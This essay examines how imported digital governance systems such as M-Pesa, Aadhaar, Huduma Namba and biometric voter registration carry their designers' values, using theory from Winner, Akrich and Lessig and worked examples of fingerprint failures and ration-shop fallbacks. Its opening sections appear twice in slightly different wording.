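# Leapfrogging with imported digital governance systems, and whose values they carry

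## Leapfrogging and the four digital systems

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older one it replaced elsewhere. The usual example is the mobile phone. In 2000 Nigeria had about 553,000 fixed lines for 122 million people, according to *Leapfrogging*, the Institute for Security Studies' study of Africa's prospects. The country never built a full copper network, and its fixed lines have reached only about 0.6 for every 100 people, compared with 91 mobile subscriptions.

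Governments have tried the same jump with institutions. A state with few bank branches, an incomplete register of births or an unreliable electoral roll can spend decades fixing these problems, or it can adopt a digital governance system, which is the software and rules used to identify, pay or register people, or to decide whether they are eligible for something. The design, software, money or model often comes from another country. These imports bring defaults, which are what the system does unless someone in the receiving country chooses otherwise. Four cases recur in the literature: M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile money service; Aadhaar, India's national identity number; Huduma Namba, a Kenyan attempt at a single identity number; and biometric voter registration, which many African election commissions now use.

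### From factories to government offices

Economists first developed the idea of leapfrogging for industry. Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1952 that latecomers to industrialisation could borrow technology that the leaders had paid to develop, and by 1985 the economist Luc Soete had used the phrase "technological leapfrogging" in an article title. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon proposed a mechanism in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993). Producers in the leading country know the old technology so well that a new one looks worse to them at first, so they keep using the old one. Producers in a poorer country have less experience with the old technology and pay lower wages, so the new technology gives them a way into the market. If the new technology later proves more productive, the poorer country overtakes the leader.

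The economist Edward Steinmueller applied the argument to computers and telecommunications in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries* (2001). He defined leapfrogging as bypassing stages of capability building or investment that earlier developers had to pass through. A country that leapfrogs still needs people who can learn and adapt the technology, access to equipment and know-how, and the other industries and services on which the technology depends. Whether a stage is safe to skip varies from case to case. Software that lays out circuit boards made drafting them by hand largely irrelevant, so a newcomer lost little by never having learned it. But experience in making things very small carries over to later generations of equipment, so a newcomer who skipped it would be at a disadvantage.

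Steinmueller also described an early government example, Malaysia's multipurpose smart card, which planners meant to distribute to two million people in 2001. Two commentators whom Steinmueller cites thought that industrialised countries would find it very hard to put a passport, a driving licence and health information on one card, because their citizens worried about confidentiality and government control. Richer countries move more slowly partly because of old equipment and sunk costs, which the Tony Blair Institute calls "lock-in effects" in its case for digital identity in poorer countries, and partly because the public objects. Public objection is also a safeguard, and a country that moves faster because nobody objected has gone without it.

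By 2017 leapfrogging had become development policy. The World Bank's *Identification for Development 2017 Annual Report* (2017) described digital identification as an opportunity to "leapfrog paper-based systems". The Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network helped fund the Identification for Development programme, whose advice was influencing about $750 million of the Bank's lending. Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar, sat on the programme's advisory council.

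### What a skipped institution may have been doing

The main objection to leapfrogging is that a legacy institution, the established body or procedure that the digital system replaces or bypasses, may have done work that the new system does not. A paper registry, for example, records who people are and also helps settle disputes about who belongs.

England's parishes began keeping registers of baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538. The historian Simon Szreter argues in *The right of registration* that much else depended on these books. They provided evidence of age, descent and inheritance, and after 1662 they also helped to decide which parish had to support a pauper. When two parishes each denied that a destitute family was theirs, a magistrate would rule on it, though in some cases the register entry was enough to settle the dispute. Szreter quotes Thomas Cromwell, the minister who ordered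 the registers, as wanting to know "whether any person is our subject or no". Orme (2026), in *A History of Parish Registers in England and Wales by John Wintrip*, writes that Cromwell gave no reason. The motive matters less here than how parishes later used the books.

A fingerprint database cannot establish a person's nationality by itself. It can show that a woman is the same person who enrolled last year and that she enrolled only once, but it cannot show a magistrate who her parents are or which parish or country she comes from. India's Aadhaar system separated identification from nationality so that it could establish that each resident was unique, as the World Bank (2017) noted in a set of principles on identification. This lets people enrol even if they cannot prove their citizenship, but officials still have to decide who belongs, using whatever other records they hold.

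The registries deserve no nostalgia. *The Settlement of the Poor*, a study of the English rules, describes migrants with certificates from another parish who ["could never fully belong"]

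## Leapfrogging and the four digital systems

Leapfrogging means adopting a newer technology without first building the older system it replaced elsewhere. The usual example is the telephone. In 2000 Nigeria had about 553,000 fixed lines for 122 million people, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Leapfrogging*, a study of Africa's prospects. The country never built the rest of its copper network, and reached only about 0.6 fixed lines for every 100 people, compared with 91 mobile subscriptions.

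Governments have also tried to leapfrog with institutions. A state with few bank branches, an incomplete register of births or an unreliable electoral roll can spend decades on repairs, or it can adopt a digital governance system, meaning software and rules that identify people, pay them, register them or judge whether they qualify for something. The design, software, money or model often comes from another country and brings defaults, which are what the system does when nobody in the receiving country has chosen otherwise. The main cases here are the Kenyan mobile money service M-Pesa, India's national identity number Aadhaar, Kenya's attempt at a single identity number, Huduma Namba, and the biometric voter registration that many African election commissions use.

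### From factories to government offices

Economists first developed the idea for industry. Alexander Gerschenkron argued in 1952 that latecomers could borrow technology that the leaders had paid to develop. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, proposed a mechanism by which a poorer country could overtake the leader. Producers in the leading country have so much experience with the old technology that a new one looks worse to them at first, so they keep using the old one. Producers in a poorer country have less of that experience and pay lower wages, so they can use the new technology to enter the market. If it later proves more productive, the poorer country pulls ahead. Perez (1999), in *Technological Change and Opportunities for Development as a Moving Target*, added that such "windows of opportunity" depend on how technology is changing in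 the leading countries.

The economist Edward Steinmueller applied the argument to computers and telecommunications in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries* (2001). He defined leapfrogging as bypassing stages of capability building or investment that earlier developers had to pass through. He cautioned that a country still needs people who can learn and adapt the technology, access to equipment and know-how, and the other industries on which the technology relies. Whether a stage is safe to skip varies from case to case. Software that lays out circuit boards made drafting them by hand a largely irrelevant skill, so a newcomer lost little by never having learned it. But experience in making very small components carries over to later equipment, so a newcomer without it would be at a disadvantage.

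Steinmueller also described an early government example, Malaysia's multipurpose smart card, which planners meant to give to two million people in 2001. Two commentators whom Steinmueller cites thought that industrialised countries would find it very hard to put a passport, a driving licence and health information on one card, because of worries about confidentiality and government control. Richer countries move more slowly partly because of old equipment, which the Tony Blair Institute calls "lock-in effects" in its case for digital identity in poorer countries, and partly because the public objects. A country that moves faster because nobody could object has skipped a safeguard.

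By 2017 the idea had become development policy. The World Bank's *Identification for Development 2017 Annual Report* (2017) presented digital identification as a chance to "leapfrog paper-based systems". The Gates Foundation and the Omidyar Network backed the programme, which was shaping about $750 million of the Bank's lending. Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority that runs Aadhaar, sat on the programme's advisory council.

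### What a skipped institution may have been doing

The main objection to leapfrogging is that a legacy institution, the body or procedure that the digital system replaces or bypasses, may have done work that the new system does not. Officials use a paper registry, for example, to record who people are and also to settle disputes about who belongs.

English parishes began keeping registers of baptisms, marriages and burials in 1538, on the orders of the minister Thomas Cromwell. Szreter, in *The right of registration*, quotes Cromwell as wanting to know "whether any person is our subject or no", but Orme (2026), in *A History of Parish Registers in England and Wales by John Wintrip*, writes that he gave no reason. Szreter argues that the registers became important as evidence of age, descent and inheritance. From 1662 they also helped to determine which parish had to support a pauper. When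 parishes disagreed over a destitute family, a magistrate could rule on it, and in some cases the register entry alone settled the dispute.

A fingerprint database cannot establish citizenship by itself. It can show that a woman is the same person who enrolled last year and that she enrolled only once, but it holds no evidence about her parents or her parish. The World Bank (2017) noted in a set of principles on identification that India's Aadhaar system separated identification from nationality in order to establish that each resident was unique. This choice helps people who cannot prove their citizenship, since they can still enrol. But officials must still decide who is a citizen, using whatever other records they have.

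Paper registries settled disputes against people as well as for them. *The Settlement of the Poor*, a study of the English rules, describes migrants who lived in one parish on a certificate from another and "could never fully belong" where they lived. Even so, somebody should find out what an old registry did before deciding that a database can replace it. United Nations statisticians reported in 2020 that a number of governments had issued biometric credentials with no connection to civil registration, the official record of births, deaths and marriages.

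### The four systems

M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in Kenya in March 2007, lets people store, send and spend money by phone. A customer gives cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper who also sells airtime, and receives a balance that she can send to someone else, who withdraws it from another agent. The service served as a bank branch for people without accounts, but it still relied on the state's older identity system, since agents check a national identity card or passport (Proudly Made in Africa, *M-Pesa*, 2014). It earned Safaricom 100.1 billion shillings in the six months to September 2026, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

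Aadhaar is a twelve-digit number tied to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The Indian government launched it in 2009, and it is now the largest government identity programme in the world. Banks and welfare offices use it to check identity, where they once relied on ration cards and other paper documents.

Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number", was the public name of Kenya's National Integrated Identity Management System. Parliament created its legal basis in 2018, and the government began registering people across the country in 2019, taking their fingerprints and photographs. The government wanted to replace separate records for identity cards, passports, driving licences, health insurance and pensions with one number and one database. Kenya was an odd candidate for leapfrogging, since the Center for Global Development (2017) had already rated its identification systems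 as reasonably robust.

Biometric voter registration records voters' fingerprints or faces along with their names, so that an election commission can remove people who have registered twice. The Democratic Republic of Congo carried out one of Africa's first large biometric registrations in 2005 and 2006, and Ghana and Kenya followed in 2012. Biometric registration replaced handwritten or typed rolls, on which double entries and dead voters were hard to find. Some commissions also check fingerprints at the polling station, a separate step that can fail even if registration worked.

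Not all of these systems are Western technology, though they are often treated that way. India designed Aadhaar, and other countries now copy it. The Modular Open-Source Identity Platform, software for national identity systems, draws on Aadhaar, so an African government that adopts it is importing from India. In *Digital Public Infrastructure*, Sang, Munga and Sambuli (2025) counted eleven countries that had adopted the platform, nine of them in Africa.

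M-Pesa was a joint foreign and Kenyan product. Omwansa (2009) traces the idea to Vodafone, Safaricom's British parent company at the time, which had British aid money for the project, but the pilot ran in Kenya from October 2005 with a Kenyan microfinance lender and a Kenyan bank. The balance between foreign and Kenyan ownership can also shift after launch. Capital FM's *Vodacom acquires 15pc Govt's stake in Safaricom after court ruling* (2026) reported that the South African group Vodacom raised its stake in Safaricom to 55% in June 2026 by buying shares from the Kenyan state. Telecompaper's *Vodacom retains Safaricom control as court fast-tracks appeal* reported that a Kenyan court later ordered the sale cancelled, and that Vodacom is keeping the shares until judges decide its appeal. Systems can therefore be imported to different degrees, and it is useful to ask which parts came from where.

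### One person's path

Take an invented tea picker, Asha, who has a right to subsidised grain and enrols in an identity system of the Aadhaar kind.

Registration comes first. A clerk copies the applicant's name, birth date and address from her papers, then scans her fingers and eyes and takes her photograph. If she has no papers, the clerk needs a rule for enrolling her, such as accepting the word of someone already enrolled. Gaps in the paper system carry over into the digital one at this step.

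The next step is deduplication, in which the software compares Asha's biometrics with every stored record to find out whether she has enrolled before. False matches become more likely as the database grows. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, and the database holds *N* people, the chance that it wrongly matches Asha with at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With 1.2 billion records, that chance is about 70% at an error rate of one in a billion and about 0.1% at one in a trillion. Engineers get closer to the lower figure by combining ten fingers with two irises and requiring a closer match, but a stricter threshold also misses more real duplicates. A false match can leave Asha without a number unless a person reviews the case.

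Some months later Asha goes to the ration shop, gives her number and puts a finger on a reader, which checks her print against one stored record. This is biometric authentication, and false rejections are now a much more serious worry than false matches. Suppose the reader wrongly rejects 2% of attempts. If the failures were random, someone who came once a month would have about a 21% chance of at least one rejection in a year. But they would be concentrated among people with worn fingerprints, so the same tea pickers and bricklayers would be rejected again and again. A match also proves only that Asha is the person who enrolled. Whether she may have the grain depends on another list, and Klaaren (2026), in *Digital public infrastructure across Africa*, treats that step, authorisation, as a separate function. Klaaren also points out that centralised authentication is instant when it works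 but stops when the internet goes down.

If the check fails, the fallback rule might have the shopkeeper send a code to Asha's phone, write her name in a ledger, or turn her away. Turning her away is an exclusion error, the refusal of a person who is entitled to the service, and it harms Asha. Using a ledger lets her collect her grain, but a dishonest shopkeeper can invent visits and sell the grain. This is leakage, in which benefits are paid out but do not reach the people entitled to them, and the public pays for it. Whoever writes the fallback rule ranks one of these harms above the other, perhaps without noticing. A ranking built into a design in this way is an encoded value.

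### AI models and alignment

An AI language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, summarise files or draft letters. Its developer then trains it further on examples and ratings of good answers and gives it written instructions. Alignment is this work of training and instructing a model to act on intended goals and values, though the definition does not specify whose intentions count. A ministry that buys a foreign model can add its own instructions, and adapting the model to the country's language, law and norms is called localisation. Where the ministry gives no instruction, the model's behaviour depends on the developer's choices and the training text. *The Leapfrog Myth*, an opinion article from Wits University, asserts that most models reflect Western cultural norms, but offers no measurements. An official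 can look up an identity system's fallback rule at a ration shop, but would have to examine a model's answers to find most of its defaults.

### Three explanations of a bad outcome

Suppose the fingerprint reader rejects Asha and she goes home without grain. The cause could be an encoded value, if the designers ranked preventing fraud above feeding everyone entitled and provided no fallback. It could be poor fit with local conditions, if the system worked well in trials but the village has a weak signal and many people with worn hands. Or it could be domestic politics, if a fallback existed and officials switched it off to report savings. The remedies differ, because better equipment or adaptation could fix poor fit but would not stop officials who wanted the refusals. The explanations can also overlap, since a government may choose a design for its strictness.

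Each kind of evidence covers part of the question. Design records can show who chose a default and which alternatives they rejected. Household surveys can show whether people's lives changed after a system arrived, but seldom which feature changed them. Randomised trials, which assign the system by lot, can isolate the effect of a check in one place under one government. Election studies can show whether rolls or results changed, but politicians choose when to adopt the technology, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Court records can show what officials did and which legal duties they ignored, but only in disputes that someone had the means to bring. Putting survey questions to AI models can show whose opinions their answers resemble, but not how a model would treat a claimant. Experiments in adapting models can show how easily a local user can change a default. Where the change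 is easy and nobody makes it, the importer shares responsibility with the designer.

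## How a technical design can carry values: the theory

People were arguing about whether machines can favour one group over another long before states bought fingerprint databases. In the best-known version of the argument, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Winner (1980) examined the claim that people can judge machines and structures by the power and authority they embody, as well as by their efficiency and side effects.

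Winner's most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. In his account, the planner Robert Moses made them too low for buses to keep out black and poor New Yorkers, who were less likely to own cars. Later scholars have disputed the story, partly because the authorities barred buses from the parkways anyway.

The mechanical tomato harvester is a better example because it doesn't depend on anyone meaning harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine so expensive that only large growers could use it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small farms. The researchers had solved the large growers' problem, and the machine worked as they hoped.

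Winner also thought that some technologies suit only certain political arrangements. Nuclear weapons, for example, need a strict chain of command. If this is right, a country that imports an identity system may also import a political decision, such as whether the police can look up anyone's address. A central database would tend to strengthen the office that runs it, whichever party was in power.

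### Scripts and code

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich, in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), compared a technical object to a film script. Designers imagine who will use the object, what those people know and who will repair it, and they build these guesses into the design. The guesses are hard to notice at home, where the users are much like the people the designers had in mind, but they become obvious when the object moves to another country.

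Akrich's main case is a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency sent to Africa, partly to create a market for the French solar industry. The wires came in fixed lengths with nonstandard plugs, so people could not easily adapt the kit to the size of a room. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes or batteries. The contractor forbade users to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year instead. The only switch was on the lamp, usually out of reach.

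The designers used non-standard plugs and left out a wall switch to keep people from tampering with the circuit, and they kept the wires short to save power. Their clients were the agency that gave the kits away and the government that received them, so the designers wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances. The people who lived with the lamps had no part in the deal, though nobody set out to exclude them.

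Users do not always follow the script. In French Polynesia, the solar systems had a regulator that cut the current when the battery ran low, sometimes while people were watching television. Customers rang for help so often in the evening that electricians wired a fuse around the regulator. Akrich therefore rejected the idea that a technology simply imposes its politics, since somebody still has to persuade people to play their parts. For an imported identity system, this suggests that trouble will start in details that seemed trivial to its designers, and that local staff will improvise around them. Designers and users will probably also blame each other, as happened when the kit's manufacturers complained of misuse and people speaking for the users complained of bad design.

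Software can regulate people in much the same way. Lessig (2000), an American law professor, wrote in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that "the code of cyberspace regulates", because it settles how easily people can stay anonymous or keep a secret. In one of his examples, a driver who shows a licence to prove that she may drive also reveals her age and address. A digital certificate could prove only that she is an adult, or it could follow a "one-card-shows-all" design and reveal everything on it each time she used it. Programmers' incentives determine which design they build, and Lessig expected code to lack privacy if neither the market nor the law demanded it. A country that imports such a system before it has a data protection law therefore gets whatever privacy another country's customers or courts demanded.

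### Gaps, transplants and copies

Winner and Lessig were mostly concerned with technology that works, while much of the writing on technology in poorer countries is about technology that fails. A common explanation is the design–reality gap, the difference between what a design assumes and the conditions where it is used. Heeks (2005), in *e-Government as a Carrier of Context*, argued that designers build assumptions from their own surroundings into a government system, explicitly and implicitly, and that these can conflict with local conditions. The project may then fail, or it may survive through accommodation, when users adapt parts of the system to their own purposes or the two sides adjust to each other. *Value Sensitive Transfer (VST) of Systems Among Countries* (2012), a study of the transfer of parliamentary webcasting from the United States to Pakistan, likewise treats differences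 in public values as a barrier to adoption.

Closing the gap between a system's design and its users' reality is not always enough, because a system can fit its surroundings well and still serve the wrong purpose. *The origins of failure* (Masiero, 2016) uses the ration card management system in the Indian state of Kerala to examine why a well-implemented system that seems to match its users' view of reality can still disappoint the people with most at stake in it.

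Countries have imported laws for much longer than they have imported machines. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, recalls Americans in Eastern Europe after 1989 who sold translated constitutions to the new republics. They came from a country where constitutional government seemed to work, but in Lessig's view they had no idea why.

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* and found that how well a country's legal institutions worked depended more on how it first received its law than on which legal family, such as English common law, the law came from. Countries did better if they had developed their law themselves, adapted what they borrowed, or had a population that already knew the borrowed law's basic principles. The comparison cannot easily rule out that better-governed countries were also better at adapting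 laws. But if the pattern holds for software, whether an identity system comes from India or France should matter less than whether the buyer adapts it and its officials understand it. *Legal Origin Theory and the transplant effect* (2018) adds that if a country is neither receptive to a borrowed law nor in need of it, the transplant raises transaction costs and makes the law less effective.

A bleaker possibility is that nobody needs the imported system to work. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for governments that adopt the outward form of a working institution from elsewhere, which hides that their own does not function. It also describes "premature load bearing", in which reformers place unrealistic demands on a new system before it can meet them, which undercuts local learning and political support. According to Devpolicy's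 *Confronting capability traps* (2011), donors find it more attractive to measure their success by the inputs they provide, or by reforms undertaken, than to create the conditions for something new to grow. In that case, an imported identity system would have millions of people enrolled but very few officials using the records.

Events after the first bad year help distinguish these theories. If the problem is a mismatch between the design and local conditions, refusals should decline as engineers adapt the system. If it is mimicry, nobody will bother to adapt the system, because the aim was only to launch it. If the design ranks one group's interests below another's, refusals will continue even when every part works, and they will affect mostly the same people each time.

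### Where a value can sit

The data fields on a registration form can carry values. A form that requires a birth certificate number turns away people whose births nobody recorded, and one that requires a street address is hard for herders to complete. Akrich found that when Côte d'Ivoire extended its electricity network, villages held land in common and elders allotted plots as families needed them. The authorities made electricity conditional on permanently dividing the land between individuals and the state, which in effect left no category for land held by a village. Villagers still had reason to accept, since they could hope for better teachers and health care once the power lines arrived.

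Forms can also require too much information. Kenya's 2018 law on digital identity provided for the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates (Agathis 2026, *DNA and GPS Coordinates, Please*). A neutrally worded rule can still do harm. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues 2026) gives the example of a rule that denies a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

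The values in a matching threshold are harder to spot. No two scans of a finger are identical, so the software scores how alike they are, and somebody decides what score counts as a match. Suppose one setting rejects 2% of genuine claimants and accepts one impostor in 10,000, while a stricter setting rejects 4% and accepts one in 100,000. In a ration network with 100,000 genuine visits and 1,000 impersonation attempts a month, the stricter setting would stop about one more impostor a year but cause 2,000 more failed first tries a month. A bank that guards large transfers might reasonably accept that, but a food ministry could end up with the same setting simply because the equipment came that way.

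A system can store fingerprints in a central database or on chip cards that their owners carry. If the prints are only on cards, the police cannot search the whole population for a match. But the registrar also cannot check whether a new applicant has already enrolled, and a person who loses her card has to start again. A government that wants to prevent duplicate enrolments therefore has a legitimate reason to build a central database, which the police can later ask to search. Designers also choose how much a shopkeeper sees when he checks whether a household is due its grain. He needs only a yes or no, but a design that reveals everything on the card could also show him the members' ages and religion.

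These settings matter more if the buyer cannot change them. Suppose a ministry wants to allow five tries at the fingerprint reader instead of three. With its own engineers and access to the code, it can change a number in an afternoon. If a foreign vendor controls the code, the ministry may have to amend a contract, and the vendor can set the price. Vendors have a respectable reason for keeping control, much like the reason for the odd plugs on the solar kit. *Regulation by software*, a law article that refines Lessig's comparison of code with architecture, points out that programs are far more fragile than concrete, since a hacker can make a program, unlike a highway, destroy itself.

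Control is even harder to share when a system learns its rules from data, because there may be no line of code to correct. In what Rystrøm and colleagues call hand-coded systems, people write the decision rules, so an auditor can at least read them, though thousands of interacting rules may be too complex to understand. With a learned system, a public body still gains some control if it can download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It can then run the model on its own computers and process sensitive files that it could not send to a company.

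### The ration shop example

A ranking of interests is easiest to see in the fallback. Suppose a network of ration shops serves 100,000 households. One person from each household comes once a month, the fingerprint check fails 2% of the time, and everyone gets three tries.

If the failures are independent, 2,000 people fail the first try, 40 of them fail the second and an average of 0.8 fail the third, so about one household a month goes without. If the 2% are always the same people, because labour has worn their fingers smooth, all 2,000 fail on every try. Over a year, independent failures produce about ten refusals, scattered among different families, while worn fingers produce 24,000, with the same 2,000 families going without every month.

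Both networks have a failure rate of 2%, so a vendor could truthfully print the same figure in either brochure. Reality probably lies somewhere between them. If 1,000 households always fail and everyone else fails about 1% of the time, the average is still 2%, and about 1,000 households a month go home with nothing. A ministry could find out which case it is in during a pilot, at almost no cost, by counting how many of those who fail once also fail the second time. That share would be 2% if failures were independent, 100% if they always hit the same people, and just over half in the mixed case. (Researchers have measured real refusals in Indian welfare schemes, and their trials come later.)

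In the worst case, 2,000 households cannot pass. The shop can then refuse them, send a code to their phones, or write their names in a ledger. Suppose 600 of the households have no working phone, and dishonest shopkeepers can invent a few claims with borrowed phones and rather more with a ledger.

| Fallback | Entitled households refused each month | Rations lost to false claims each month |
|---|---|---|
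| Refuse | 2,000 | 0 |
| Code sent to a phone | 600 | 100 |
| Ledger | 0 | 500 |

Which row is best depends on how bad a stolen ration is compared with sending a family home without food, and engineering cannot settle that. If the two are equally bad, the ledger is best, with 500 losses against 700 for the phone code and 2,000 for outright refusal. The phone code becomes best once a stolen ration is more than one and a half times as bad as sending a family home without food. Outright refusal is best only if a stolen ration is more than fourteen times as bad. A ministry that runs this network without a fallback is acting on that last ratio, which few ministers would defend in public.

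### A test for an encoded value

The term "encoded value" would be useless if it covered every bad result. As a working test, a design encodes a value if another design was available, the choice shifts burdens from one group to another, and the people who bear those burdens did not choose it, whether or not anyone intended the result. The solar kit meets this test because standard plugs existed, the non-standard ones spared the donor the risk of damaged equipment but left the households worse off, and the households had no say. Refusing people without a fallback also meets it if the ministry could have kept a ledger.

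A machine that merely breaks does not meet this test. Suppose a fuse blows in one shop's reader and everyone who comes that day goes home without grain. The ministry could not have chosen a reader that never breaks, and the loss falls on whoever happened to come. But if the reader stays broken for five weeks because the contract reserves repairs for a technician in the capital, the repair clause does meet the test.

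The case is less clear when a system fails in a village without a phone signal. The designers may have known nothing about the place, which looks like poor fit. But if they could have included an offline mode and left it out to save money, the villagers lose service because of that saving, and the failure reflects both poor fit and an encoded value. The designers' ignorance affects how much to blame them, but it is no longer an excuse once complaints arrive.

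The Polynesian regulator is awkward in another way, because it annoyed its users but also protected their equipment. Still, its designers could have fitted more capacity, at greater expense, or given households a meter to plan by. They ruled out the meter because they did not believe that users would put protecting the battery ahead of their own wishes. So the regulator did carry a rather paternalistic value.

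The weakest part of the test is the requirement that the people who bear the burden did not choose it. If an elected parliament debated the ration fallback and voted for refusal, the 2,000 households would have had a vote in the election and lost. It is probably more useful to ask whether people with worn hands, or someone speaking for them, could object before the launch and get an answer. If they could, the result looks like a product of domestic politics and has little to do with the foreign designer.

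A design can also meet the test without being wrong. The ledger can meet it too, since taxpayers pay for the false claims and most have never heard of the rule.

### The claim that technology is neutral

Some writers deny that a technical design carries any values. Agathis, who studied the lawsuits over Kenya's digital identity system, calls digital infrastructure "an ethically neutral technology". On this view, it can serve an authoritarian regime or bring people into public life, depending on the goals of those who wield it, its regulation, and the social and political setting.

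There is good evidence for part of this. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that identical algorithms can produce different results in different organisations, though they also hold that the architecture determines which options exist. The Polynesian electricians used a fuse to undo a design decision. In the ration network, all three fallbacks could run on the same readers and the same database, so a campaigner who blames the readers may be overlooking the minister's responsibility.

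Defaults take effect before any user makes a decision. If a fingerprint check fails on the day a network opens, the software already has a set response, whether or not a minister has ever thought about it. Lessig gives the example of RealJukebox, a music program that secretly searched its users' hard disks and reported back to the company that made it. The users had made no decision about this because they did not know it was happening. The company first defended the practice and then promised to stop.

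Agathis's own article gives the reply some support. A few pages after the claim of neutrality, Agathis criticises "economic" identity schemes, with Aadhaar as the leading example, for establishing that a person is unique while leaving out legal status. This objection is to the schemes' design and would apply whoever ran them.

If officials know that a default setting exists and can change it quickly and cheaply, a defender of neutrality can fairly say that it is only a starting point, and that a government which leaves it alone has made a choice. If a district officer can turn on the ledger from her own desk, her government is responsible for the refusals after the first few weeks. But if the change needs a paid request to a vendor abroad and takes eight months, the vendor's setting determines until then whether 2,000 households get their grain.

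## Design records: who chose the defaults in M-Pesa, Aadhaar and Huduma Namba

The people who built M-Pesa, Aadhaar and Huduma Namba left some record of who set the defaults and why, but the records differ a lot in quality. Two of M-Pesa's managers wrote its history, India's identity authority published its reasoning for Aadhaar at length, and Kenyan officials explained Huduma Namba mainly in court, after campaigners sued them.

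### M-Pesa: from loan repayments to sending money home

Nick Hughes, the Vodafone executive who started M-Pesa, and Susie Lonie, who ran the project in Kenya, published *M-PESA* in 2007, a few months after the launch. Hughes needed outside money because a small payments experiment in Kenya would not have won funding over other projects inside Vodafone. The British aid ministry had a £15 million fund that paid half the cost of private projects to improve access to finance. It gave nearly £1 million, which Vodafone matched. The grant shaped at least one default. The project had to reach rural areas, where fewer people speak English, so Lonie's team wrote the menus and messages in both English and Swahili.

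Lonie first tried to buy the software. Vendors had designed every platform on the market around Western banking, so the team hired a British company, Sagentia, to write a new one. The team also considered giving agents card terminals, but learned from visiting shops that the poorer and more remote ones could never afford them, so agents got $40 mobile phones instead. M-Pesa was imported software, but its designers had rejected several foreign defaults before anyone wrote the code.

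M-Pesa's designers intended it for repaying small loans. Their partner in the pilot, the microfinance lender Faulu Kenya, lent to groups of about 20 people who met every week and gave their repayments to a treasurer. The treasurer took the cash to a bank, sometimes on a long bus journey, with other members as bodyguards. In October 2005 nearly 500 borrowers got free phones and began repaying through eight shops. The borrowers soon found other uses for M-Pesa. Traders paid each other, and some businesses left their takings in it overnight because the banks had closed. Travellers deposited cash at one end of a journey and withdrew it at the other. One woman sent her husband his bus fare home after he was robbed.

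The designers had also assumed that borrowers would use the phones they were given. About half already owned a phone, so they carried the M-Pesa SIM card in a wallet and kept losing it. The team then moved the accounts to the borrowers' usual numbers.

Faulu, the microfinance partner, got much less out of the pilot. Its clerks printed the electronic records and typed them back into the old system. Borrowers who could repay by phone had less reason to attend the weekly meetings, which Faulu valued for more than collecting cash. M-Pesa replaced only the part of this existing institution that its designers saw a use for. When Safaricom and Vodafone went national, they left Faulu out because including a microfinance lender in a mass launch looked too complicated. Safaricom's commercial team settled on "Send Money Home", with three functions: depositing and withdrawing cash, sending money to other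 people, and buying airtime.

Users had far less influence over the commercial terms. Airtime dealers remained the agents, deposits were free, and the sender paid a fee. In Hughes and Lonie's example, a shopkeeper paid 60 shillings to send 7,000 in two parts, a fee of a little under 1%. The menu was on the SIM card and customers registered with Safaricom, whose executives saw the service as a way to keep subscribers. Safaricom ran M-Pesa locally, but Vodafone owned, hosted and developed it. The main servers had moved to Britain before the pilot began, because the British engineers had to wait more than a minute between clicks.

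Kenyan authorities set some of the terms too. The identity check at registration, which Retail Banker International also reported, made it hard to join for people whom the state had never registered. An early press account, NextBillion's *Dial M for Money*, reported that the central bank tolerated the service as long as it paid no interest and did not invest customers' money. The central bank therefore set the default that M-Pesa balances earned nothing. Kenya had no rules for electronic money at the time. The central bank questioned the company closely, then wrote that it had no objection, and M-Pesa launched ten days later.

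Users mostly overturned defaults whose removal also helped Safaricom, because more uses meant more fees. By contrast, Hughes and Lonie mention no debate about opening the service to customers of other networks, which would have weakened Safaricom's hold on its subscribers. Perhaps nobody raised the idea, or perhaps the two managers left it out of an article about a success. They were candid about much that went wrong, but their account covers only the first months of the service and cannot show whether Kenyan families became better off, a question that household surveys later examined.

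### Aadhaar: a number without entitlements

In March 2006 the Indian government approved a scheme called "Unique ID for BPL families" (families below the poverty line), according to the civic group Common Cause's *Unique Identification Project*. Ministers later decided to combine it with a planned population register, and in January 2009 they created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) as an office attached to the Planning Commission. The digital rights organisation Access Now (2021) also credits private software developers with introducing the project. The project ran under an executive order until Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016, the year enrolment passed a billion people. Kafila's *Beware of Aadhaar* (2025), which is critical of the project, adds that the government bypassed the upper house to pass the Act and dropped a provision for parliamentary oversight.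 So officials and engineers made the main design choices, and legislators voted on them when it was very late to change anything.

Aadhaar's most unusual design choice was to issue an identity that carried no entitlements. R. S. Sharma, the first director general of the Unique Identification Authority of India, defended this in *Revisiting foundations of Aadhaar* (2016). A ration card shows that a family may buy subsidised grain, but people also use it to prove who they are. Sharma's team separated these functions. The authority would establish that each person was unique, and other departments would decide what that person could have. The authority therefore didn't have to decide who was poor or who was a citizen, either of which would have greatly slowed enrolment.

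Sharma also explained why Aadhaar was a number rather than a card. A chip card cost about 100 rupees, so 1.2 billion of them would have cost about 120 billion rupees, not counting replacements. People lose cards, and an official with a connection can check a number against the database. Sharma thought a smart card unnecessary "in a connected world", but many ration shops were not connected. Frances Zelazny noted this dependence on the internet in a footnote to *The Evolution of India's UID Program* (2012), a study for the Center for Global Development.

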